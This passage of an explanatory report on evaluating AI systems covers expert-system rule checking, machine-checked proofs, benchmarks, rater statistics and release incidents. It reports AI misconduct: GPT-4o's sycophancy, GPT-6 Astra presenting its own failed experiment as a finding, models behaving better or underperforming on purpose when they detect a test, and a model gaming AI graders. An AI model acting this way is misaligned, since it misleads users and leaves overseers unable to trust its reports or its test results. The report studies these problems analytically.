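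The program first collects all the rules that set the same quantity in the same context, such as the dose of one drug within one combination of drugs. It finds every condition that these rules mention, lists every combination of answers and works out which rules apply to each. Suwa and colleagues show what it found for the drug Cytoxan after somebody had added one rule and deleted another. With three yes-or-no conditions, there are eight combinations:

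| Blood counts allow a full dose? | First cycle of chemotherapy? | First cycle since radiation? | Dose under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 250 mg/m² |
| No | Yes | Yes | 250 mg/m², reduced for low counts (two identical rules: **redundancy**) |
| Yes | Yes | No | Previous dose plus 50 mg/m² |
| No | Yes | No | None (**missing rule**) |
| Yes | No | Yes | 250 mg/m² or the previous dose, whichever is lower |
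| No | No | Yes | One rule reduces the dose for low counts and another does not (**conflict**) |
| Yes | No | No | Previous dose plus 50 mg/m² |
| No | No | No | None (**missing rule**) |

The conflict concerns patients whose blood counts are too low for a full dose. ONCOCIN stops trying rules once one has supplied a value, so the rule it tried first would have determined whether such a patient's dose was reduced. A test run would have shown a single plausible dose without revealing the conflict.

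For each gap, the checker drafts the missing rule in English and leaves the dose blank for an expert to fill in. It cannot tell whether 250 milligrams is the right dose. An expert must also identify the combinations that are medically meaningless and therefore need no rule. While the Stanford team was building ONCOCIN, the checker did find rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. Redundant rules may do no harm until somebody edits one and forgets the other. *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* describes a later program that also finds circular chains, in which each rule needs another's conclusion before it can apply.

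Every additional yes-or-no condition doubles the size of the table. Ten conditions give 1,024 combinations, twenty give about a million, and thirty give

2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824.

A computer can still search a billion rows for gaps and conflicts, but an expert confirming the dose in each row would need 34 years, working nonstop at one row a second.

Because the rules are readable, their builders can often avoid this. If thirty conditions fall into three groups of ten, and no result depends on more than one group, then three tables with a total of 3,072 rows can replace the billion combinations. Builders can also group the values of a number that the rules treat alike. One ONCOCIN rule makes the same adjustment for every white blood cell count from 1,500 up to 2,000, so checking one count in that range checks them all. Dijkstra wanted to make this kind of inference about his multiplier, but nobody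 can yet make it about a language model.

### Replies written in advance

A conversation is harder to put in a table, because people can type anything. Woebot, a mental-health chatbot, limited what the chatbot could say by using replies that people had written in advance. If such a chatbot has 5,000 replies, a clinician who spends a minute on each can read them all in about two working weeks, and after that users will only receive sentences that someone has approved. A generative chatbot uses a language model to compose its replies during the conversation, so the clinician can only read a sample.

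However, an approved sentence can still be sent at the wrong moment. If a user writes that she has hardly eaten since her mother died, and the program matches only the word "eaten", it might send a reply about healthy meals. To rule this out, the clinician would have to check replies against the messages that trigger them, and there is no list of those messages. A generative chatbot would probably interpret the message better. Its developer gives up control over what it can send in exchange for replies that fit what the user wrote. Reading the script cannot show whether control or fit matters more to patients, so finding out requires a trial with them.

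Wang and colleagues recommend that regulators focus on particular uses of AI and their effects rather than on the technical properties of models. For a generative mental-health chatbot, this would give the evaluator a definite target, such as whether the chatbot responds safely to a user in crisis, but the clinician would still have no finite list of replies to read.

### When a program checks the model's work

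Rules can also check what a language model produces. A model asked to fix the divisor function may write a different program each time, but the same unit tests can check every version. The developer can discard the programs that fail and ask again, so if the tests are good, the model's unreliability mostly just slows the work.

If the tests sometimes pass wrong programs, asking the model again does not make a passing program more likely to be right. Suppose that one in 100 of a model's programs is right, and that one in 1,000 is wrong but passes the tests. Then one in eleven of the programs that pass is wrong. On a harder task, where only one program in 10,000 is right and one in 1,000 is still wrong but passes, ten in eleven of the programs that pass would be wrong.

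A proof checker leaves far less room for this. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that somebody has checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that a computer generally has to do it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that proof checking suits language models well because the checker will reject an invalid proof and make the model try again, so it does not matter if the model produces nonsense. The checker is a small program, so people can examine it far more closely than they can examine the model.

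In formal verification, engineers write a specification, a precise statement of what a program must or must not do, and prove that the program meets it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that this used to take years of expert effort. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem reported that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse.

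The libraries came from a Google project that tests software by fuzzing, which means running each program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any causes a crash. According to the Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the researchers automatically converted these existing tests into specifications. Claude then wrote about 180 million lines of proof. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, from each of 239 starting points in the code, the program is guaranteed to exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on any input smaller than 64 megabytes.

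The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could only ever try a negligible share of them. The proof covers them all because it is based on the compiled code itself rather than on samples of its behaviour. For this one property, it serves as a complete test. OpenNET reports that the attempt also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

The guarantee holds for a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux, and a real machine might differ from the model. It also covers only what the specification mentions. A library that turned every photograph upside down without crashing would meet the specification. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that automated tools rarely detect this kind of error, in which software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should work. A proof can establish more when the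 rule is written down. In the same project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression method, conforms to its published standard.

Mathematicians relied on the same kind of check in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who worked with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Nobody could have read it overnight, but Lean's users had certified it as correct by the next day.

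*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records the checks run on the proof. All 175,187 parts compiled without errors. The proof depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had added the conclusion as an assumption. Several independently written checkers also accepted the proof. This mattered because a checker can itself have bugs, and Lean's had needed a repair earlier in the year. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two of the checkers are mathematically guaranteed never to accept an invalid proof, as long as set theory is sound. The checks also ran on an inert copy, so any malicious code in the original could not affect them.

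### What people still have to read

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to decide whether that statement means what they intended. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's proof ended in exactly that statement.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, shows how someone can misstate a theorem in Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive whole numbers. Someone might write it in Lean as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the claim is false. People would discover this mistake because nobody could prove the claim.

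A statement that is true but weaker than intended gives no such warning. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code in about 38 of these does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a lesser result from the same paper. Anyone who had heard only that the paper came with checked Lean code could easily have believed that a computer had confirmed the whole paper.

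Sometimes the statement of a theorem is itself long. The classification of finite simple groups, one of the largest theorems in mathematics, now has a machine-checked proof whose statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post says its author had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest definitions.

The same is true of software. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's AI agents proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The proof is 6.5 million lines long and depends on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which specify what the code should do and how the processor behaves. An AI agent wrote these specifications with human guidance. Reading them is a serious job, but they are about 250 times shorter than the proof, and a misunderstanding there would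 do the most damage.

MYCIN had readable rules and repeatable behaviour, yet eight specialists could not agree on whether penicillin alone was acceptable. Claude has neither and might write a different proof on every attempt, but computers could check whether this proof was valid. For judging a single piece of work, an agreed specification that a machine can check is therefore more useful than a predictable system. Such a check provides no assurance about the next piece of work, which needs its own check, whereas a correction to one of MYCIN's rules would have applied to every later patient the rule covered.

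Most people who use an assistant have neither advantage. The son could write rules for the length of his father's eulogy and the names it must include, and a program could enforce them. But he could not write a rule for whether the eulogy does his father justice, and if he asked the assistant again tomorrow, he would have a different eulogy to judge.

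## Benchmarks and release records: what tests predict and what they miss

A developer has neither readable rules nor a specification that a program can check for most of what an assistant does, but can still test the assistant on samples of work. Benchmarks provide a sample before release, and users provide a much larger one afterward that nobody designed.

### One grid for many tests

Early language models were hard to compare because each developer chose which benchmarks to report. In 2022, researchers at Stanford University put the tests into a single grid called Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, or HELM. Each row was a scenario, meaning a task on a particular kind of text, such as summarising news articles. Each column was one of seven metrics: accuracy, calibration (whether answers that a model considers 80 percent likely are right 80 percent of the time), robustness to typing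 errors and similar changes, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. The 16 core scenarios and seven metrics made 112 cells, and the team could fill 98 of them.

The grid could show, for example, that an accurate model lost much of its accuracy when the text contained spelling mistakes. It also made omissions easier to see. The Stanford team acknowledged some, including questions in neglected dialects of English and measures of trustworthiness. All the core scenarios were in English, and none was a conversation.

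Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) describes problems that arose when the company let the Stanford team run HELM on its models. Anthropic had trained Claude on text that labelled the human's and assistant's turns in a fixed way. HELM sent every model the same kind of prompt, without those labels, so Claude sometimes gave uncharacteristic answers and its scores were misleading. Adapting the prompts to each model would have been fairer to Claude but would have made the models harder to compare. Results for a new model could also take months.

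Simpler tests had similar problems. MMLU is a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on 57 tasks, from mathematics to law. Anthropic found that changing "(A)" to "[A]", or adding a space before the answer, could change a model's accuracy by about 5 percent. Some questions had wrong answers in the key, and others may have been in models' training data. Anthropic also tried BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tests from more than 450 authors, but gave up on it. The company found bugs in some of the tests, and working out which of the 204 tests mattered would have been a separate research project.

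Another experience at Anthropic supports HELM's use of several columns. The company tested its models for social stereotypes with a benchmark called BBQ, which scores bias from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning none. Some models scored 0, and the team was pleased. Then a colleague who had helped create BBQ asked whether the models were answering the questions at all, and it turned out they were not. An accuracy column next to the bias column would have shown this at once.

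### Rating questions and models on the same scales

Even a full set of average scores is little help in predicting how a model will handle the next request. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 79.8 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) points out that this figure doesn't distinguish easy problems in the set from very hard ones. The paper makes the strongest case so far that broad evaluation can do better, by using the same scales to rate what each question demands and what each model can do.

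Of the 18 scales, eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's beliefs, and five cover broad fields of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need for it, because both can make a question harder without requiring more ability. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or above", with a written description and three example questions for every level. For example, in a well-known psychological test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away. Working out that Sally will look in the basket may rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth number is the chance that a guess is wrong, which is 75 percent for a question with four options.

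Rating thousands of questions by hand would be very expensive, so the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five people rated a sample and discussed their ratings until they reached a consensus. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with that consensus at an average of 0.86 across the scales.

To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues take the questions on which no other demand is higher than this one. They work out the model's success rate at each level and fit an S-shaped curve:

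probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a))).

Here d is the question's demand level, k sets how steeply success falls as d rises, and a is the model's ability. When d equals a, the probability of success is one half. On knowledge of natural science, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 and answered 62 percent of the selected questions correctly. Adding 500 copies of every level-5 question would push its accuracy below 40 percent but leave its ability at 4.3. Average accuracy therefore depends heavily on which questions are chosen, while the ability score depends on them much less.

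The same ratings show problems in the benchmarks. One set of civil service examination questions is supposed to test logical reasoning, but the questions also require considerable ability on most of the other scales, so a low score could have many causes. Several tests of reasoning about time cover only a narrow range of difficulty, so they would hardly distinguish a good model from a very good one.

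The researchers trained a separate forecaster for each model, which uses a question's 19 numbers to estimate the probability that the model will answer correctly. They compared it with two alternatives that work from the question's text: a small language model given extra training to predict success, and a simpler method based on average word meanings. The table's ranking score is the chance that the forecaster gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

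| Questions to forecast | The 19 ratings | Trained language model | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Tasks absent from the training data | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Whole benchmarks absent from the training data | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

These are averages over 15 models, with more weight on the stronger ones. The ratings are no better than the trained language model on familiar tasks, but they predict better on unfamiliar ones. Their probabilities are also closer to the actual success rates on new benchmarks, differing by 3.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12.1 for the trained language model. The method does produce useful forecasts. Forecasting from a model's overall accuracy alone would score 0.5 in every row, because it gives all questions the same probability.

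The results are less encouraging for the strongest model, OpenAI's o1, which answered 84 percent of the questions correctly, more than any of the other 14 models. The ranking score for o1 fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while GPT-4o's fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of this drop to a shortage of very hard questions, which left forecasters too few failures by the best models to learn from. Models have improved a great deal since then, so forecasters for current ones would need much harder questions. The researchers propose extending the scales to 10.

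The method also works better for some requests than others. The scale for knowledge of the social sciences and humanities was the worst at separating a model's successes from its failures. The question about the bridge would depend on this scale, because it includes history. The method offers almost nothing for the eulogy, because few of the benchmarks demanded much skill in verbal expression and the researchers could only use questions with answers that could be marked right or wrong.

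The work appeared in Nature in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary from one of the institutions involved, reports that the forecasts were about 88 percent accurate on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. GPT-4o answered 71 percent of the 2025 questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been right equally often. The forecasts improve on that baseline, but by less than the 88 percent figure might suggest.

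All of this assumes, as the *ADELE technical blog* states, that cognitive tasks share common ground and that a moderate number of basic capabilities may be enough to describe them. If those capabilities were all that mattered, two questions that made the same demands on them would be about equally hard for the same model.

### Easy questions, sixteen times in a row

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a paper Google researchers released in November, provides evidence against this, although it mainly concerns consistency. Most people can answer its questions in about a minute. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The researchers made three variants of each question by changing names, the order of clauses or the layout, while keeping the task and its difficulty the same. The finished exam has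 136 families of four, or 544 questions, and 18 models answered every question six times.

Besides pass@k, which needs only one success, Kelly and colleagues use a stricter score that requires every attempt to succeed. If a model answered a question correctly c times out of six, the chance that four of those answers, drawn at random, are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from c. A model that was right five times out of six would score 83 percent on single tries, but only 5/15, or 33 percent, on this measure. For a whole family, the researchers multiply the scores of its four questions, which gives the chance of sixteen correct answers in a row.

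The five best models were right on 96 to 98 percent of single tries. They got all sixteen answers right for an average of 86 percent of families, ranging from 80.5 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. The weakest model in the study, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, was right on 69 percent of single tries and got all sixteen right for 19 percent of families, but it got at least one of the sixteen right for almost every family.

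The fall from 97 to 86 percent is much smaller than chance alone would cause. If every answer independently had a 97 percent chance of being right, the chance of sixteen right answers in a row would be 0.97¹⁶, or about 61 percent. The models did better than that because their errors cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times. A user can discover the other half by asking again, because the answers vary, but will get the same kind of failure every time on the questions the model always gets wrong.

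Failures also cluster within families, to a surprising degree. Among the twelve best models, most families with any failure had failures on just one of the four questions. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which drew 78 wrong answers out of 108, while the other three drew 11 in total. Since the researchers designed the four questions to make the same demands, the rubrics of Zhou and colleagues would presumably give them almost the same ratings, and a forecaster using those ratings would miss the difference. This is the lack of continuity that Littlewood and Strigini described in ordinary software. The comparison with the rubrics is inexact because the general scales cover only text, while more than half of the exam's questions include a picture and errors in visual perception account for 73 percent of the wrong answers.

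A model's score also depends on the setting at which it is tested. When Kelly and colleagues let Gemini 4 Carbon reason for longer, its strict score rose from 55 to 97.5 percent on mathematics and similar tasks, but only from 67 to 70 percent on vision tasks.

None of these figures measures how often assistants fail on everyday requests. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model from an earlier panel had got it wrong at least once, so the exam is a collection of known weak spots. This is less unfair to the current models than it sounds, because 16 of the 18 came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions. The 86 percent also has no comparable human figure, because nobody asked a person to get sixteen right in a row. Four people tried the first question in each family, once each, and 90.8 percent of their answers were right, which is lower than the best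 models' score on single tries.

### Leading the index and doing the work

GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored highest on that exam, is also one of the two leaders on Epoch AI's index. The index combines many benchmarks into one number, which hides differences in how a model does on each. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that an earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

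The benchmarks used in such comparisons can be unsound too. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch approved one benchmark in its latest reviews and judged three to be flawed. It could not reach a verdict on another four because too little information about them was published.

Epoch therefore also tests models on its own work. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, without human help. Evaluators marked the results against the criteria Epoch applies to its staff, so a score of 100 percent would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

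Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65 percent. They stress that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of that work. In a small experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set their text limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A test that checked only whether the experiment ran and produced a report would have missed this error, because catching it required someone to read the report and understand why the finding was wrong.

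A month later, Hong tested the next versions. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra again fell short of Epoch's standard, as did four other models.

A top score on the index therefore did not mean a model could do the work, but the two studies are a weak basis for ranking the models. In the October study, scoring 80 percent instead of 20 on a single task would have raised a model's average by more than five points, and with one attempt per task, there is no way to tell how much of a score was luck. One organisation supplied every task and set the standard. Hong and colleagues had dropped a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Like the Google exam, the study leaves out what models already do well, so its scores understate how much of the job they can do.

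### A release that passed its tests

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o did well in testing but badly in use, and the episode is unusually well documented. According to the company's accounts, the update combined the new reward based on users' ratings with fresher data and better use of what the model remembered about a user. OpenAI thought each change looked beneficial on its own, but together they seem to have made the model sycophantic, partly because the new reward weakened the influence of the main one, which had been limiting flattery.

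Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but nobody doing hands-on tests explicitly reported sycophancy, and some of the experts were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the approval of users in its trial than to the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout finished on a Friday. Users identified the problem that weekend, and by Sunday it was clear to OpenAI that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and started to restore the previous version on Monday. According to OpenAI, besides flattering people, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

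A larger trial would probably not have prevented this. The A/B test seems to have correctly measured whether users liked the new answers at the time. Testing ten times as many users would have made that measurement more precise, but OpenAI needed to measure something else, such as whether the model would still object to a bad plan when the user was keen on it.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy to its release tests, and that problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could block a launch even when the measurements looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try updates early, and announce even small changes to the model.

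In November 2026, OpenAI's users complained about almost the opposite fault. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's review of GPT-6.2 Astra, describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. The reactions Mowshowitz collected were mostly negative. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the launch that the company had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with". People who post their opinions of a new model are not a random sample of its users, so these reactions cannot show how common the problem is. But they fit the model's shortfall on Epoch's work tasks better than its first place in the Google exam, where every question specifies the task exactly.

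### When the model recognises the test

All these tests assume that a model behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. Since 2025, developers and outside evaluators have reported that this assumption is not always safe. Some models write in their reasoning that a situation looks artificial or is probably a test, and some behave better when they detect a test.

A simple calculation shows what this does to a clean test record. Suppose that a model recognises a fraction r of the tests and always behaves well in those, while in the rest it behaves as it would in real use. Only (1 − r)n of the n tests then provide any evidence. By the rule of three, if none of them produces a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is

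3 / ((1 − r)n).

With 1,000 clean tests, this bound is 0.3 percent if the model recognises none of them and 3 percent if it recognises nine in ten. If it recognises all of them, the tests provide no bound. The evaluator usually doesn't know r, the share of tests the model recognises. Counting how often the model mentions a test in its reasoning gives only a rough estimate, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it without changing its behaviour.

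A model's ability to recognize that it is being tested matters most for tests of conduct, such as whether it will deceive a user or help with a dangerous request. Knowing that it is being tested will not help a model count the mugs in a picture if it lacks that skill. But a model could do worse on purpose, for example to hide an ability that might lead its developer to restrict it. Evaluators can make tests of conduct harder to recognize by building them from real conversations and files. This also helps with the older problem that test questions differ from what people actually ask.

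A model can also do well on tests for the wrong reasons without recognising that it is being tested. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, even when that is not what the user meant. If so, adding more tests with the same kind of grader would make the model look better, but the developer would learn nothing new.

### What an incident proves

Somebody has to think of a failure before writing a benchmark for it. But OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o before the update, and other researchers had already published tests for it. The episode therefore shows a gap in OpenAI's release tests, but it is poor evidence that testing could not have found the problem. The mathematical arguments against a complete test do not depend on this episode, because they hold however well a company tests.

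Incidents are also a one-sided record. To know how well a developer's tests work, one would want the share of serious problems that they catch:

problems caught before release / (problems caught + problems missed).

Outsiders usually learn only about the problems that tests missed, so they can't calculate what share the tests caught. If OpenAI's tests missed one serious problem in a year, they could have caught one other (half the total) or 99 others (99 percent), and the public would have seen the same news stories. Developers describe some of the problems they fix before release, but nobody keeps a full count. The number of missed problems is also uncertain. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery because it was blatant, but a model that agreed with them only slightly too often might have stayed in use for months.

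Benchmarks are better evidence than release records of how often a model fails on a known kind of task, because the evaluator knows how many questions the model faced and can count the successes as well as the failures. Released systems are better at revealing kinds of failure that nobody had listed. Developers could get more from both if they wrote down before each release how often they expected particular problems to occur, and afterwards published what happened. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation that produced forecasts of this kind for misaligned behaviour.

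The same sort of record would help in judging the testers' unease. The testers were right about GPT-4o, and OpenAI has since said it will take such warnings more seriously. But the company has not published how often its testers felt something was off about a model that turned out to be fine. Without that number, it is hard to say how much a tester's unease should count against good results from thousands of users.

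## Rating studies: unaided human judgement and creative writing

OpenAI's expert testers and trial users came to different conclusions about the same update to GPT-4o. People often disagree when they judge open-ended work, and how an evaluator should respond depends on why they disagree.

### Noise, taste and bias

Suppose the man who needs a eulogy asks two relatives to mark the assistant's draft out of ten. His sister gives it a 5 and his uncle gives it an 8. The difference may be noise, if she read it late at night and would have given it a 7 the next morning. It may also be taste, if she wants jokes in a eulogy, the uncle finds them disrespectful, and both would say the same next week. Bias is an error that raters share, so it may not show up as disagreement. Both relatives may have marked the draft too high because it is long and fluent, without noticing that it credits the father with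 a medal he never won.

Asking more relatives reduces noise. Four times as many raters halve the noise in the average.

Adding more raters does not remove differences of taste. If 60 percent of people prefer one eulogy to another, a panel of three will choose the less popular one 35 percent of the time, and a panel of 25 about 15 percent of the time. A panel of a thousand would almost certainly identify the majority's favourite, but the 40 percent of people who prefer the other eulogy would not be making a mistake.

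Adding more raters does not remove a bias they share. If every rater scores long pieces half a point too high, the average score for those pieces will also be half a point too high.

### How many ratings a small difference takes

Even if noise is the only problem, it can easily hide a real difference between two models. Suppose one model's answers are better by 0.2 points on average on a ten-point scale. The quality of each model's answers varies between samples, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 1.0, and different people's ratings of the same answer have a standard deviation of 1.5.

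The squares of independent standard deviations add up, so a single rating has a variance of 1.0² + 1.5² = 3.25. The difference between two such ratings has twice that variance, 6.5. With 50 prompts, one answer per model and a different rater for each answer,

standard error of the difference = √(6.5 / 50) ≈ 0.36.

This standard error is nearly twice the difference the evaluator is trying to detect, and the worse model would score higher about 29 percent of the time. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take 6.5 / 0.1² = 650 prompts. Even then, a conventional significance test would detect the difference only about half the time.

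The evaluator could instead keep the 50 prompts and ask k people to rate each answer. The standard error is then

√(2 × (1.0² + 1.5²/k) / 50).

With 25 raters per answer, the standard error is about 0.21. This design needs 1,250 ratings per model, nearly twice as many as the 650-prompt design, and is only half as precise. Even with unlimited raters, the standard error would be 0.2, because 50 answers are a small sample of what a model might write.

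Pairwise comparison, in which the same person judges both answers, is a cheaper improvement. Some people mark everything harshly, and their harshness cancels out when they compare two answers. Suppose the standard deviation of 1.5 combines differences in general harshness, with a standard deviation of 1.2, and differences in reactions to a particular answer, with a standard deviation of 0.9. Pairwise comparison would then reduce the number of prompts needed from 650 to 362.

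Most pairwise studies ask only which answer is better. People find this easier than choosing a number, but it doesn't measure how far apart the answers are. It also always produces a winner, even between two bad eulogies. If people favour long answers too much, comparing answers in pairs doesn't correct that bias.

### Twenty-five raters for each answer

Most human preference datasets have too few raters per answer to show how people differ. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, note that such datasets typically have about three. If people are evenly divided between two answers, three raters will be unanimous a quarter of the time, and in those cases the dataset will record a clear preference that does not exist.

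Jiang and colleagues therefore collected 25 judgements of each item. They started with 37,426 short English requests that people had sent to GPT-4, and used GPT-4o to class 26,070 of them as open-ended and 8,817 as having a single valid answer. The open-ended requests form a dataset called Infinity-Chat, and 58 percent of them ask for creative content. For each of 50 open-ended requests, people rated 15 answers from 1 to 5 and compared ten pairs of answers, which gave 18,750 ratings and 12,500 comparisons.

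To measure how divided the raters were about a pair, the researchers calculated

disagreement = 1 − (larger camp + half the ties) / all raters.

Raters often disagreed about which answer was better. For some pairs, their ratings were spread almost evenly from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. Disagreement is scored from 0, when everyone prefers the same answer, to 0.5, when equal numbers prefer each. A tie counts as half a vote for each answer, so if 12 people prefer one answer, eight prefer the other and five call it a tie, disagreement is 1 − 14.5/25 = 0.42.

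These figures combine noise and taste. To separate the two, researchers would have to show the same people the same pairs again some weeks later. People who reverse their choices add noise, while people who repeat them probably have a stable preference.

Jiang and colleagues also compared the average human ratings with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four AI judges. The automatic scores matched the human averages less well when the answers were of similar quality or when people disagreed about them. If a reward model scores one of two answers higher, training will push the assistant towards that answer even if people like both equally.

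However, some of this drop would occur even with a perfect scorer. Suppose ratings of one answer have a standard deviation of 1.0, so the average of 25 ratings has a standard error of 0.2. If the true averages of the answers also have a standard deviation of 1.0, a scorer that gave each answer its true average would have a correlation of 0.98 with the measured averages. If the evaluator keeps only answers of similar quality, whose true averages have a standard deviation of 0.2, the same scorer's correlation would be only 0.71. A fairer benchmark would be how well one group of people predicts another group's average on the same answers.

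### Good answers that are all alike

Rating answers one at a time can also miss a fault that appears only when they are read together. If a thousand people ask for a eulogy and each gets one that compares life to a river, each person may be satisfied, and an evaluator who rates the eulogies separately may give them all high marks.

Jiang and colleagues looked for this kind of repetition by giving 100 requests to 25 models and collecting 50 answers to each request from each model. They measured similarity with an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A similarity of 1 means that two lists point in the same direction. In 79 percent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's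 Qwen models wrote the same sentence when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

These numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is between 0.1 and 0.2. But any two eulogies for the same man will share his name, his family and much of their vocabulary. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter baseline, pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

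The best-known example in the original study was a request for a metaphor about time. Schaeffer and colleagues gave the same request to 15 newer models, and 80.5 percent of the 750 answers compared time to a river. They also tried eleven other topics and found that answers about time were among the least varied, so this example overstates how similar the models' answers are in general. Nobody has yet collected matching answers from people, many of whom might also compare time to a river.

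### Expert writers and general readers

Differences of taste matter most in an evaluation when whole groups of people differ, because the result then depends on whom the evaluator recruits. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) found such a difference between trained writers and other readers.

The researchers recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing, and asked them to imitate 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Each writer received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a summary of the new passage's content, then wrote up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024, received the same instructions. In a second condition, the researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each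 of 30 living authors.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages without being told which was which. They judged which was better written and which was closer in style to the author's original passage, which they were shown for the style comparison. The table shows how often they chose the AI passage. It also gives each group's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

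| AI method and question | Writers chose AI | General readers chose AI | Writers' kappa | General readers' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only: closer in style | 29% | 51% | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Instructions only: better written | 27% | 57% | 0.41 | 0.08 |
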